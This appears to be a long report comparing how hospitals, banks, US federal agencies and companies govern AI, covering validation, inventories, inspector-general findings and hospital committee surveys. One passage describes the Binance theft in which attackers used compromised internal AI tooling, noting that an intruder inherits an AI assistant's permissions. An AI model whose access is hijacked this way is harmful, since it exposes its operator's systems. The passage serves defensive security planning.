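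A bank can often correct its mistakes with money, whereas Larkmere can't undo a patient's bleed. If a tool quotes the wrong fee to 4,000 customers, the bank can search its letters, recalculate each case and refund the difference. But trouble at one bank can spread to others. For *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*, Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026) spoke to six people familiar with regulators' efforts, some of whom feared that cyberattacks or rogue agents could undermine global financial stability.

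Unlike a company's customers, the people a benefits agency serves can't go elsewhere. Companies worry more about trade secrets, contracts and advice that doesn't fit the customer. *Deploying Large Language Models with Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Prabhune and Berndt, 2024) describes a pilot at an IT product company in which a language model searched internal documents. The company's customers ran different versions of its products, so an answer that was right for one customer could be wrong for another.

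The official definition of harm affects what reviewers look for. US bank supervisors define model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences. A letter that wrongly tells a widow she may lose her house could cost the bank very little, so a reviewer who measured only financial exposure might rate the tool that wrote it as low risk. The bank's separate compliance and complaints teams should catch such a letter, but only if someone sends them the tool to review.

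### Who has the authority

#### Three lines of defence in a bank

Large banks had a system for governing models long before ChatGPT. Model risk management treats every model, such as one that estimates whether a borrower will repay, as a possible source of loss that someone independent has to check. US supervisors set out the practice in April 2011 in guidance known as SR 11-7. Banks usually divide the work into three lines of defence:

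1. The business unit that builds or buys a model, uses it and answers for its results.
2. A risk group outside that unit, which validates the model and can restrict or reject it.
3. Internal audit, which checks whether the business unit and the risk group did their jobs.

In 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced SR 11-7 with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*. It keeps the central idea of "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by people with relevant expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing to get things changed. Internal audit should judge whether the bank's practices are rigorous and whether staff follow its policies, but generally shouldn't repeat the validation.

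The example of Larkmere's nurse member shows why effective challenge needs all three conditions. She had expertise, because she knew how patients describe side effects, and independence, because she had no stake in the drafting tool. But she had little influence. She had one vote in seven, and her objection led only to an extra task for the pharmacist. In a bank with a strong risk group, a validator with the same doubt could delay the launch until someone had counted the messages that the filter missed.

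The revised guidance gives banks latitude in how they organise validation, on the grounds that the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review and not on the organisation chart. Separation does not guarantee rigour, since a separate department can still approve everything it sees. But an examiner can check in minutes whether a validator reports to the head of lending, while judging the rigour of a review takes days. A bank that saves money by merging validation with the function it reviews will also find it easier to claim that its reviews are still rigorous than to demonstrate it.

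#### Boards and chief AI officers in federal agencies

US federal agencies work under a White House budget office memorandum, M-25-21, dated 3 April 2025. Digital Government Hub's *OMB M-25-21 Accelerating Federal Use of AI* lists its main requirements, which include chief AI officers, AI governance boards, AI strategies and risk management for high-impact systems. Large agencies must have a board chaired by the deputy secretary or an equivalent official. A deputy secretary is more senior than an informatics chief who leads a hospital committee, but has less time to read test results.

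The chief AI officer has an awkward job. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) calls for this officer to "champion" the agency's AI goals and for agencies to cut bureaucratic bottlenecks, but the same officer can also waive a safeguard. At Larkmere, this would be like letting the director of primary care decide whether the pharmacist's checks were necessary.

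A reasonable argument for the arrangement is that an officer with no responsibility for results has little reason to approve anything, and people soon learn to avoid that office. OMB also tells agencies to let their heads delegate risk acceptance to suitable officials, so that someone close to the work can decide quickly. The arrangement is safer if somebody else, such as the board or an inspector general, reads the waivers.

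#### AI councils in other companies

Most other companies have no supervisor who asks how they govern AI, so they choose their own arrangements. A typical AI council includes people from legal, privacy, security, human resources, technology and the business units. Its power usually comes from controls the company already has. The security team can block a website, the purchasing department can refuse to sign a contract, and IT can withhold a licence.

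Hadley and colleagues interviewed people in finance, health, technology and other sectors, and found that model governance was already robust in finance. The interviews suggested that a review board works best when leaders support it and it fits into the organisation's existing controls. The largest obstacle was tension with financial goals. All the interviewees were technical staff who build and test systems, so lawyers or customers might describe review differently.

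In a 2025 report by the International Association of Privacy Professionals, 77 percent of more than 670 respondents from 45 countries said their organisation was working on AI governance. About half of AI governance staff worked in ethics, compliance, privacy or legal teams. Both figures are probably too high for companies in general, because the survey was likely to attract privacy professionals. "Working on" governance can also mean anything from drafting a policy to having a council with a veto.

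The consulting firm McKinsey surveyed 1,491 people in 101 countries in July 2024 and published the results in March 2025. Among respondents whose organisations used AI, 28 percent said the chief executive was responsible for overseeing AI governance, and 17 percent said the board was. Oversight by the chief executive was correlated with a larger self-reported effect of generative AI on profit. Chief executives may take more interest in AI where it is already profitable, so the correlation does not show that their oversight raises profits. Profit also does not measure whether the oversight prevented any harm.

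### The evidence asked for

#### Validation when the output is a number

The revised bank guidance divides validation into three parts. Conceptual soundness concerns the model's design, assumptions and data. Outcomes analysis compares the model's output with what later happened. Ongoing monitoring checks whether the model still works as customers, products and markets change.

Suppose a bank's model gives each of 10,000 borrowers a 3 percent chance of default, so about 300 should default. If 520 do, luck is not a plausible explanation, and the risk group can order the business unit to correct the model or limit its use. The bank can also test the model on data from years that were not used to build it, before using its scores to make loans.

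Banks normally validate a model before they use it. If an urgent business need makes that impossible, the Federal Reserve suggests that they inform the people involved of the model's limits, restrict its use or monitor it more closely. A hospital might call this a pilot, but the bank version has the advantage of treating early use as an exception that someone has to justify.

#### Models the bank cannot inspect

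Banks have bought models from outside firms for decades, and the sellers often keep the code, data or methods secret. Under the guidance, a bank may use these models but is still expected to validate them. It should learn what it can about a model's design, development data and performance, and keep comparing the model's output with real outcomes. An outside party may do the validation. If the bank customises the model, it should document, justify and evaluate the changes.

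For some models, studying the theory behind them is less practical than benchmarking, which means comparing one model with another. A bank could use this method on a rented language model that reads complaints and picks out those that allege fraud:

- Ask the vendor how it built and tested the product, and record what it refuses to disclose.
- Run the product on 1,000 old complaints that experienced staff have already sorted.
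- Run a second company's model on the same complaints, and have staff read every case on which the two disagree.
- Read a random sample of the cases on which they agree, because models trained on similar text can make the same mistake.
- Treat the bank's own standing instructions as a customisation, and repeat the test whenever they change.

This will show how often the product misses a fraud complaint, but not why. The bank cannot predict how the product will perform when customers start to describe a new kind of fraud. Frequent tests can partly make up for this, but they take more staff time.

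Drafted text is harder for a bank to test, for the same reasons as in a hospital. Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026) quotes the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, as saying that the problems of more advanced AI include a lack of explainability and "validation challenges where industry approaches are evolving". So banks have no settled method for checking letters, despite decades of practice with credit models.

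Banks have a useful habit of assessing the combined risk of their models. Under the revised guidance, banks should consider models that depend on one another or share data, assumptions or methods. If 30 of a bank's tools run on one developer's model, a bad update could damage all 30 at once, even though each looked low-risk when assessed individually.

#### Minimum practices in federal agencies

Under M-25-21, a use of AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* lists what agencies must have in place for each such use:

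- tests before deployment;
- an impact assessment;
- monitoring for adverse effects;
- training and assessment of the people who operate it;
- fail-safes that minimise harm;
- a consistent appeal process;
- a way for users to give feedback.

A hospital committee would recognise most of this list, except for the appeal. If an agency uses AI to help refuse a person's claim, that person should be able to have the decision reviewed. Larkmere's record of its decision names the people who can switch off the drafting tool, but it includes no way for patients to question a reply.

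An agency must have a plan to suspend high-impact AI that doesn't perform adequately until it complies. If proper mitigation is impossible, the agency must stop using the tool altogether. OMB's requirements apply to the AI function, not to the whole information system around it. This keeps the review small, but it can leave out a faulty data feed that makes a good model give bad answers.

#### ISO/IEC 42001

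A company with no specific rules to follow can use ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023. It is a management standard, like the better-known ones for quality and information security, so it sets requirements for how an organisation runs its AI work, not for how accurate a model must be.

A software company that wanted a certificate for its customer support assistant would follow roughly these steps. Its managers define which products and offices the system covers, adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities. Staff assess the risks to the company and, separately, the possible effects on individuals, groups and society. They compare their controls with the 38 in the standard's annex and explain which they apply and which they leave out. Internal auditors check that people follow the procedures, senior managers review the results, and the company corrects what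 went wrong. An outside certification body then audits the system and returns for regular surveillance visits.

The standard doesn't require an AI council, though one is an obvious way to carry out several of its tasks. The standard helps mainly by requiring someone to keep records and act on them. Its main weakness is that a company can follow a careful procedure and still approve a poor tool. A certificate may also cover only one product or one part of the business. If Larkmere's vendor offers one as evidence, the committee should check what it covers and still ask for the vendor's test results.

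### The outside rules

US bank supervisors changed their approach twice in 2026.

| Date | Document | Effect on language models |
|---|---|---|
| April 2011 | SR 11-7 | Set general principles for models, years before modern language models existed |
| 17 April 2026 | SR 26-2, the revised guidance | Replaced SR 11-7 and left out generative and agentic AI |
| September 2026 | Playbook for state bank examiners | Gave examiners questions, documents and risk tiers they may use for AI |
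| 4 November 2026 | OCC framework for examiners | Covered generative and agentic AI, without setting expectations for banks |

The April guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It defines a model as a complex quantitative method that produces quantitative estimates, which would fit a tool that drafts letters badly. A footnote also excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks should rely on their general risk management and governance for these tools. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, confirmed that reading in a speech on 1 May, according to Law360's *OCC Says AI Presents A Double-Edged Sword To Banks*.

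The guidance isn't enforceable. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) states that a bank will not face supervisory criticism for failing to follow it. Supervisors can still act if poor control of models leads to a violation of law or unsafe practices. As of April, the agencies planned to ask for public comment on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems.

Leaving out the newest models was sensible because detailed rules for a technology that changes every few months would soon be out of date. But it also left banks without a common reference point for the tools they understand least. A bank that had applied SR 11-7 to its chat assistant could keep doing so, but a manager who wanted to skip validation could now cite the footnote.

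The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) partly filled the gap in November. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), an executive order of 29 September replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The framework uses the new term for the same technologies.

In its framework, the OCC (2026) tells examiners to look at what could go wrong, how much freedom the tool has and how closely people watch it, rather than how advanced the technology is. A simple rule-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. The OCC also tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk, because it mostly changes risks that banks already manage, such as fraud, credit losses and breaches of consumer law. The agency prepared the document with the help of AI, and a human reviewed, edited and approved it.

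According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), examiners may look for a complete inventory, a named accountable owner for each use, and approval at meaningful stages of a tool's life. They may also look for a written record, made before deployment and after a material change, of what a tool can do, what data it can reach and when a person must review or suspend it. The scope, frequency and independence of the bank's checks may depend on how quickly the model changes and whether an outside firm updates it continuously.

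Nearly all of those sentences use "may", and no bank has to follow the framework or use it to assess itself. But banks know that an examiner may ask these questions, and Morrison Foerster presents the document to its clients as a guide to what examiners may consider. A bank without an inventory would probably rather build one than explain to an examiner why it has none.

Bank supervisors other than the OCC are also asking about AI. State agencies supervise about 79 percent of US banks, and Pape (2026), in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, reports that their umbrella group published the examiners' playbook. Anand and colleagues write that the Federal Reserve and two other US regulators have asked banks whether they use Chinese-developed technology or AI agents in cyber defence, and whether they can control increasingly autonomous systems. The Bank of England and the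 European Central Bank are pressing banks to improve their recovery plans. Hospitals rarely face such questions about their chat assistants.

Companies outside banking must follow general laws on privacy, employment and consumer protection, and those that operate in the European Union can have the same deployer duties as hospitals under the AI Act. ISO/IEC 42001 is voluntary, though a large customer can require it in a contract.

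### What the federal inventories show

Federal agencies must publish lists of their AI uses, so outsiders can check their compliance in a way they can't with a bank or a hospital. *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO, counted 571 listed uses at 11 agencies in 2023 and 1,110 in 2024.

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put the minimum practices in place for high-impact uses or end those uses. FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done and read their inventories later that month.

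| Agency | What the inventory or the agency reported |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Completed the compliance entries for 90 high-impact uses, and withdrew four from deployment or retired them |
| Labor | One high-impact use, with all the practices in place; paused or ended any use that fell short |
| NASA | One high-impact use; a spokesperson said it had proper safeguards, but the inventory listed monitoring as unfinished and the independent review as not done |
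| State | Retired one high-impact use; gave no information about appeals for the other two |
| Environmental Protection Agency | One deployed high-impact use that did not yet meet every requirement; moved a records system out of the high-impact class |
| Energy | Moved both of its deployed high-impact uses out of that class |
| Homeland Security, Justice, Commerce, Transportation, and Health and Human Services | No updated inventory and no reply |

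The deadline had some effect. Labor and Veterans Affairs both stopped using tools that fell short, which few hospitals report doing. It probably helped that an agency that did nothing was supposed to lose the tool. But that rule works only if someone enforces it, and several departments let the date pass without any public update. Homeland Security, which uses an app to identify people from photographs, had been through a long partial shutdown. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution didn't accept the shutdown as an excuse, since the agencies had known the date for a year.

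The Energy Department's two uses were Microsoft's Copilot assistant and Copilot Studio, a tool for building assistants, both at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The lower rating exempted them from the minimum practices. That rating may well be right, because an assistant that edits emails isn't a principal basis for decisions about anyone's rights. But it would be wrong if a manager at the laboratory started using the assistant to rank job applicants. The department did not respond to FedScoop, so outsiders can't tell whether it lowered the rating because it thought the first one was mistaken or because it wanted to avoid the requirements.

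The memorandum also allows waivers where a minimum practice would create an "unacceptable impediment" to critical operations. FedScoop found few agencies using them. One was the Department of Energy, whose chief AI officer had waived the independent review for a tool that searches documents at Los Alamos National Laboratory, although the inventory did not class the tool as high-impact. The low number of waivers is weak evidence of good compliance, because an agency can avoid needing one by moving a tool into a lower class or leaving an entry blank.

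Some agencies failed at the earlier step of listing their AI uses. MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns* reports that the Small Business Administration published no inventory for 2021 to 2024, though the law required it to, and released its first in March 2026. That inventory listed seven uses, none close to full implementation.

All these inventories are self-reported, and NASA's shows how far a spokesperson's statement can differ from the entries. GAO also found that, as of January 2026, the budget office's guidance behind the inventories did not fully address eight of ten privacy challenges that experts identified. Even so, a reporter could find the discrepancy at NASA quickly because the agency had to publish its list.

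### Two companies that restricted a model before releasing one

Samsung let staff in its semiconductor business use ChatGPT in the spring of 2023, and within weeks employees had pasted confidential material into it, including source code. Bloomberg reported in May that Samsung had banned generative AI on company devices and internal networks while it worked on a safer way to use such tools. Samsung did this because it could not easily retrieve or delete the code once it was on another company's servers. That November it presented its own language model, Gauss, which its employees were already using.

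According to news reports at the time, JPMorgan Chase restricted employees' use of ChatGPT in February 2023 as part of its normal controls on outside software, before anything had gone wrong. In the summer of 2024 it released LLM Suite, an internal portal where staff can use models from OpenAI and other developers under the bank's own data controls. About 60,000 employees had access at first, and more than 200,000 later.

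In both cases, the company objected to where the data went, and resolved this by changing the data's route while keeping the same kind of model. Neither decision is publicly linked to a named AI council. Security and technology managers seem to have been able to decide without one because they already knew how to judge this kind of problem.

JPMorgan was able to release a tool to many employees, but the number with access does not measure how often the tool's answers were wrong. The bank's staff waited well over a year for an approved replacement for ChatGPT. Nobody has published how many of them used ChatGPT on their phones in the meantime, so it is hard to judge whether the benefit of the restriction justified the wait.

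### When the company's own tool becomes the risk

An internal AI tool can create new risks even after it has been approved. In late October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, a large cryptocurrency exchange. Greig (2026) reports in *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft* that the company listed "compromised internal AI tooling" among the attackers' methods. US agencies blamed North Korea, which denied any role.

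The tool was one part of a long operation. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, the security executive Ori Segal said that the other steps needed no AI, and that the novelty lay in the victim's AI, not the attacker's. Segal runs a company that sells detection software, and his account relies on what Binance has published. His point is still useful because in most reviews, committees ask whether a tool might make a mistake. They should also ask what an intruder could reach by taking it over.

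How much an intruder could do through an AI assistant depends more on the assistant's permissions than on the model. If the assistant can read only one folder, the intruder gets only that folder, but if it can act on many employees' computers, the intruder may be able to as well. The accuracy tests in a normal review would not reveal this risk, because a tool can answer every question correctly and still have far more access than it needs.

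Binance also said it lost time because it had to devise procedures for revoking access while the theft was under way. Working with other platforms, it froze about $2.85 billion in assets. It has since rebuilt or replaced the affected systems, tightened its controls on devices and hired a security firm to check its findings. A company can write and rehearse a procedure for cutting off a tool in advance. If the tool is an AI agent, the rehearsal should include revoking all its passwords and permissions.

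Segal adds that an employee who suspects a mistake may have personal reasons to keep quiet. He recommends that companies promise in advance not to punish people who report one. This resembles the amnesty for unapproved AI tools that some people suggest for hospitals, but a delay of a few hours can do far more harm in the cases Segal describes.

### What the institutions could take from each other

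Hospitals could adopt the banks' third line of defence without setting up a new department. Once a year, someone outside the committee could pick ten approvals and check whether each condition was met. At Larkmere, the reviewer would ask for the pharmacist's last six reports and check whether 50 replies had been read each month. The committee is poorly placed to do this itself, because a missing report may be partly its own fault. A small hospital could swap reviewers with a neighbouring hospital.

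Larkmere's inventory could also show which tools share an underlying model. If the drafting tool, the ambient scribe and the discharge summaries all depend on one developer, the committee can retest the three together after an update and plan for all three stopping at the same time.

Hospitals could follow federal agencies in publishing an inventory of the AI they use. Veterans Affairs runs a large health system, and its high-impact list includes AI that helps review results from colonoscopies and breast exams. Another hospital can read the list before it buys a similar product. Staff have to keep the entries accurate, and vendors may object to some details. But even a short public list would let patients ask about a tool that affects them, and an appeal route would give them a place to send their questions.

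OMB also tells agencies to reuse one another's data, models, code and assessments of AI performance, whereas hospitals mostly repeat each other's tests. Agencies don't always share either, and GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) urges them to collect and apply the lessons from their AI purchases.

Hospitals, in turn, have more to offer on checking text. A bank could adapt their lists of errors and severity scales, replacing "omits a stopped drug" with "quotes a fee that the contract doesn't allow". It could also plant errors in drafted letters, as in Larkmere's inbox test, to find out how many its staff catch. Companies and agencies could follow hospitals in giving frontline staff a seat on the committee, since a complaints handler knows which customers misread a letter, just as a nurse knows which patients never name their medicine.

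The silent run could be especially useful to government agencies. For a month, a benefits office could have a tool draft decision letters without sending them, while staff write the real ones as usual. Reviewers would then compare the two sets and count the cases in which the tool would have wrongly told a family that its payments had stopped.

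## How well the committees have worked

A committee can meet every month and still miss half of the AI tools in its hospital, and even reviewing every tool may not make patients safer. National surveys show fairly well how many US hospitals have a committee, and partly show how much those hospitals check. There is far less evidence about whether the checks change what happens to patients.

### How many hospitals have a committee

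The best national figures come from a yearly survey by the American Hospital Association. It goes to each hospital's chief executive, who passes it to whoever knows most about the hospital's health IT. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) analyses the answers for the federal health IT office. In 2024, 66 percent of the hospitals that used predictive AI said a dedicated committee or task force was accountable for evaluating it, 60 percent named department heads, and 41 percent named IT staff.

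Three-quarters of the hospitals named more than one body, and about a quarter named four. Several reviewers may catch each other's mistakes, but each may also assume that another has done the testing.

The 66 percent covers only hospitals that used predictive AI. About 71 percent of hospitals used such models in their record systems, so a dedicated committee was evaluating them at about 47 percent of all hospitals. Only 51 percent of hospitals answered the survey. Chang and colleagues weighted the answers by size, ownership and similar traits, but weighting can't correct for hospitals that didn't answer because they had little to report. If only half of the non-responding hospitals with predictive AI had a committee, the true share would be about 58 percent rather than 66.

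Figures on committees for language models come from smaller and less typical samples. *Environment scan of generative AI infrastructure for clinical and translational science* found that 28 of 36 US research institutions had a formal committee or task force for generative AI. Seven had none and one was unsure. The organisers had invited 64 institutions, so the share among all those invited could be as low as 44 percent. The 36 are also some of the country's leading medical research centres, and 27 of them were still only experimenting with generative AI.

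Many committees appear to be at an early stage. In 2025, the Healthcare Financial Management Association and the research firm Eliciting Insights surveyed finance leaders at 233 health systems. Of these systems, 88 percent used AI of some kind, but only 18 percent had both a mature governance structure and a fully formed AI strategy. A health system could have a committee without meeting that standard. In the Censinet survey, too, more organisations had a committee than required its approval.

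### How much of the AI in use gets checked

Chang and colleagues report that 82 percent of hospitals with predictive AI evaluated it for accuracy in 2024, 74 percent evaluated it for bias, and 79 percent monitored or evaluated it after launch. These figures include hospitals that checked only a few of their models.

| Check on predictive AI, 2024 | All or most models | Some or few models | Don't know | Remainder |
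|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 71% | 11% | 15% | About 3% |
| Bias | 57% | 17% | 21% | About 5% |
| Monitoring or evaluation after launch | 58% | 20% | 18% | About 3% |

Very few hospitals said they checked nothing. Far more answered "don't know", even though the survey was meant for the person who knew most about the hospital's software. Some of those hospitals probably do test for bias, perhaps in a data science team that has little contact with the IT department. But if the best-informed person can't find out whether anyone tested the software, the hospital's records of its reviews can't be much use.

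A study that Nong led in *Health Affairs* reported figures that look much worse. According to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don't always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*, 61 percent of hospitals with predictive models tested them locally for accuracy and 44 percent tested them for bias.

The two analyses mostly agree when they use the same year and threshold. Nong's team used the 2023 survey and seems to have counted only hospitals that checked all or most of their models. By that standard, Chang and colleagues' 2023 figures are 63 percent of hospitals for accuracy and 44 percent for bias. Including hospitals that checked only a few models raises these figures to 80 and 73 percent. A year later, the share of hospitals that checked all or most models had risen to 71 percent for accuracy and 57 percent for bias, a real improvement if hospitals answered accurately.

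The survey answers are hard to interpret because a hospital that tried a model on 50 old cases would give the same answer as one that ran it silently for six months. The survey also doesn't show whether hospitals ever rejected or withdrew a tool because of a bad result. Nong's team found that hospitals were less likely to evaluate models for billing and outpatient follow-up than models for clinical care, although a billing model can also prevent a patient from getting care.

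### Language models arrived faster than figures on testing

All of these evaluation figures concern predictive AI. The national surveys show how many hospitals use language models, but not how many test them. Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025) found in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* that 31.5 percent of 2,174 hospitals had a language model built into their record system in 2024, and another 24.7 percent planned to have one within a year.

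Hospitals adopted generative AI faster than they had planned. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) report in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* that 61 percent of hospitals used it within their electronic health record (EHR) system in 2025, or 77 percent when tools outside that system are included. Seventy-three percent of hospitals used ambient scribes, and 42 percent used tools that write patient-portal messages, like Larkmere's. About three-quarters of the hospitals using these messaging tools got them solely from their EHR vendor.

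Roughly 82 percent of hospitals evaluated their AI risk scores for accuracy in 2024, but that figure does not cover the scribes and drafting tools that many hospitals started using afterwards.

Everson and colleagues compared hospitals' use of language models with how they checked their predictive models. They counted how many of three checks (accuracy, bias and monitoring after launch) each hospital applied to most or all of its predictive models. Based on their figures, about 23 percent of the hospitals that already used both kinds of model applied none of the three, and fewer than half applied all three.

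The most thorough hospitals were slower to adopt language models. Among hospitals that had one or planned to adopt one within a year, those with all three checks were 12 percentage points less likely to have one already than those with a single check, after adjustment for other differences. Everson and colleagues suggest that some of the more thorough hospitals wanted stronger evidence first.

The surveys can't show that careful review caused the delay, though it may well take longer. Large hospital chains often make one decision for dozens of hospitals, and a few such decisions can shift the national figures. For-profit hospitals had an unusual pattern of this kind, with 6.5 percent using a language model in 2024 and 51 percent planning to within a year. The adjustment accounted for ownership, but apparently not for which chain a hospital belonged to. No one measured whether the hospitals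 that waited had fewer errors.

### Large and small hospitals

| Hospitals, 2024 | Predictive AI in the record system | Language model in the record system |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 100 beds | 59% | 27% |
| 100 to 399 beds | 80% | 34% |
| 400 beds or more | 96% | 42% |
| Independent | 37% | 16% |
| Part of a multi-hospital system | 86% | 39% |

Chang and colleagues found that small, rural and independent hospitals were also less likely to test their predictive models locally. In Nong's study, testing was more common at hospitals with high operating margins and at those that had built models themselves, which already employ people who can test them.

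Whether a hospital has a language model seems to depend more on its record system than on its size. Nearly half of the hospitals using Epic had a language model in 2024, compared with about one in six using Oracle. Once Everson and colleagues accounted for the vendor, experience with predictive AI and other traits, they found no clear difference between large and small hospitals.

By 2025 the smallest rural hospitals were catching up in their use of AI. Richwine and colleagues found that critical access hospitals, mostly remote hospitals with about 25 beds, still lagged in predictive AI after adjustment but did not clearly lag in generative AI. Generative tools can help doctors there with their notes, but they are the hardest kind to test, and these hospitals have the fewest people to test them. Even a small hospital needs some kind of review as soon as its vendor switches on an AI scribe.

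### What the Veterans Affairs inspector general found

Surveys rely on what hospitals say about themselves, whereas an inspector can ask for the documents. The independent Office of Inspector General (OIG) at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) reviews the department's health system. VA OIG's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026) examined two general chat assistants, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, which VA gives its staff for work that may involve patient information.

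VA already had a thorough process for its ambient scribe, which it had classed as high-impact and therefore subject to the federal minimum practices. It had not classed the chat assistants as high-impact, so they were exempt. VA's AI leaders compared the assistants to search engines. The inspectors rejected the comparison because a search engine finds existing pages, whereas an assistant writes new text.

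Two VA employees had built an application for sharing prompts, the instructions users give an assistant. Of its 135 prompts, 79 were clinical, and 56 of those were for writing clinical notes. Staff were therefore using the assistants for much the same work as the scribe, but without its safeguards. If VA had treated each widely shared prompt as a separate tool, as Larkmere could do with its discharge summaries, the overlap would have been obvious.

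Nobody had clear authority over all of VA's AI work. Two AI offices coordinated it without a formal governance relationship, and other offices and field staff could develop or buy AI without formal approval. The AI lead at VA's patient safety centre had managed to get one meeting with the digital health office. One leader told the inspectors that the guidance was to push risk management "down to the lowest reasonable level". That fits the instruction to cut bureaucracy in a White House budget office memorandum, but the memorandum also requires safeguards in proportion to the risk.

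The inspectors then searched VA's safety reporting system, which receives about 180,000 reports a year, and found no mention of AI. If AI had played a part in one report in 10,000, there would have been about 18 such reports in a year. It is more likely that nobody was recording AI's involvement, since the reporting form had no category for AI and nothing marked which notes an AI assistant had written.

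The OIG reports that controls were missing but does not identify any patients harmed by the assistants. VA could not measure how much staff used them for clinical work. To indicate the risk, the inspectors cite a study that found a hallucination rate of 1.5 percent in AI-written clinical notes. Of those hallucinations, 44 percent were major, meaning that they could affect diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. Without testing, VA doesn't know whether its own assistants do better or worse.

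The inspection changed how VA governs AI. VA OIG's preliminary memorandum, *Review of VHA’s Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), warned in January of a potential patient safety risk. VA's AI leaders then gave the patient safety centre a place on the subcommittee that assesses AI, and the centre planned to add an AI category to the reporting system. VA accepted two of the three final recommendations outright and the other in principle, and aims to complete all three by April 2027.

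VA had completed its compliance entries for 90 high-impact uses, but these did not include the chat assistants. A hospital can likewise report that every tool on its list meets the rules while its staff rely on one missing from the list.

### Whether review changes what happens to patients

The figures institutions report mostly measure their committees' activity. Duke's programme was overseeing 52 models when its founders published their framework. UW Health has reported how many deployments and retirements it has made, and CommonSpirit how many uses it has rejected. These figures show that the committees are active and that some turn proposals down, but not how many errors they have kept from reaching patients.

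Interviews have a similar limit, because staff who like a review process may still miss errors at the same rate as before. Larkmere's inbox test would detect this. The people whom Wells and colleagues interviewed for Advocate Health's FAIR-AI framework could say what they wanted from a review and what worried them, and later interviews can show whether staff find the process clear, slow or useful.

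Individual cases show more clearly how a review can change what a hospital does with a prediction. The Association of Health Care Journalists describes a double-booking tool at the University of California, San Francisco, that predicted missed appointments from traits such as ethnicity, financial class and body mass index. Clinicians there judged that the tool might harm patients, so the health system instead responded to likely absences with flexible times, video visits and help with transport or childcare. To show that patients benefited, the hospital would need to compare missed appointments and time with the clinician before and after the change.

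One hospital usually has far too little data to measure an effect on serious errors. Larkmere's tests suggested that about 0.4 percent of the replies it sent about medicines would contain a serious error. If better review halved that rate, clinicians would have to read about 11,700 replies from before the change and as many from after it to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, according to the standard formula. At three minutes each, reading them would take about 1,170 hours. Larkmere would need more than two years to produce that many replies, and by then its vendor would probably have replaced the model.

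There is also no easy comparison group. Nobody sees the errors a refused tool would have made, or how an approved tool would have performed without the committee's conditions. Hospitals with strong committees also tend to have more money and staff, either of which could explain a better safety record.

A shared trial could deal with some of these problems. Twenty small hospitals that use the same AI scribe and have no review of their own could join a shared review service. Ten, chosen at random, would start this year and the rest next year. Clinicians would check a sample of notes for serious errors without knowing which hospital each note came from. No hospital would lose an existing safeguard, and each would have to read only a share of the notes. Because notes from the same hospital resemble each other, the trial would need more of them than the simple sample-size formula gives.

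### What the research literature measures

Two systematic reviews from 2026 show that the literature leans heavily towards advice. *Artificial Intelligence Governance in Health Systems* found 19 governance frameworks among 10,175 records. Only six came from primary studies, in which researchers gather their own evidence. Seventeen of the 19 scored 3 or less on a scale from 1 to 7 for implementability, which covers matters such as the resources an institution would need and the obstacles it should expect. Fourteen scored 3 or less for the methods behind them.

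Liao and colleagues' account of one health system, UW Health, had the best score for implementability, a 6, but scored only 2 for methods. The working-group paper by Parker and colleagues, which has supplied much of what is known here about how committees divide their work, was rated low quality overall, with 37 percent. Such papers are good sources of practical detail, but their recommendations don't have the standing of a tested treatment. The label "high quality" is also relative, because the reviewers divided the 19 frameworks into thirds by score, and the top third began just above 51 percent.

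The other review, *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model*, narrowed 2,351 articles to 29. It found limited empirical evidence that governance frameworks work, reported that few had been tested extensively, and called for randomised trials. However, both reviews searched for frameworks, and this one excluded performance evaluations with no governance content, so they could have missed a study that counted errors before and after a committee began its work.

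The maturity model ranks institutions on five levels, with the overall level determined by the weakest area. To reach Level 3, a hospital needs a named governance body with decision rights, documented internal validation that includes checks on patient groups, and live monitoring with a way to report incidents. Under these rules, VA's chat assistants would fall short of Level 3 however many committees VA had. The model is a sensible way to find gaps, but its levels describe what an institution has in place, and nobody has shown that patients fare better at Level 4 than at Level 3.

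### Certification and accreditation

Outside bodies now offer to inspect a hospital's AI governance. The Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI published their guidance in September 2025. HIT Consultant (2026) reports that the commission followed it in June 2026 with a certification in the responsible use of AI. The certification's five areas correspond roughly to the seven elements of the guidance. The last column gives examples of what Larkmere could show a reviewer.

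| Certification area (2026) | Related elements of the guidance (2025) | What Larkmere could show |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | Formal governance structures | The charter and the record of the pilot decision |
| Effective data management | Patient privacy; data security and use protections | Contract terms and access logs |
| Risk and bias reduction | Risk and bias assessments | The risk-tier answers and the test on Spanish messages |
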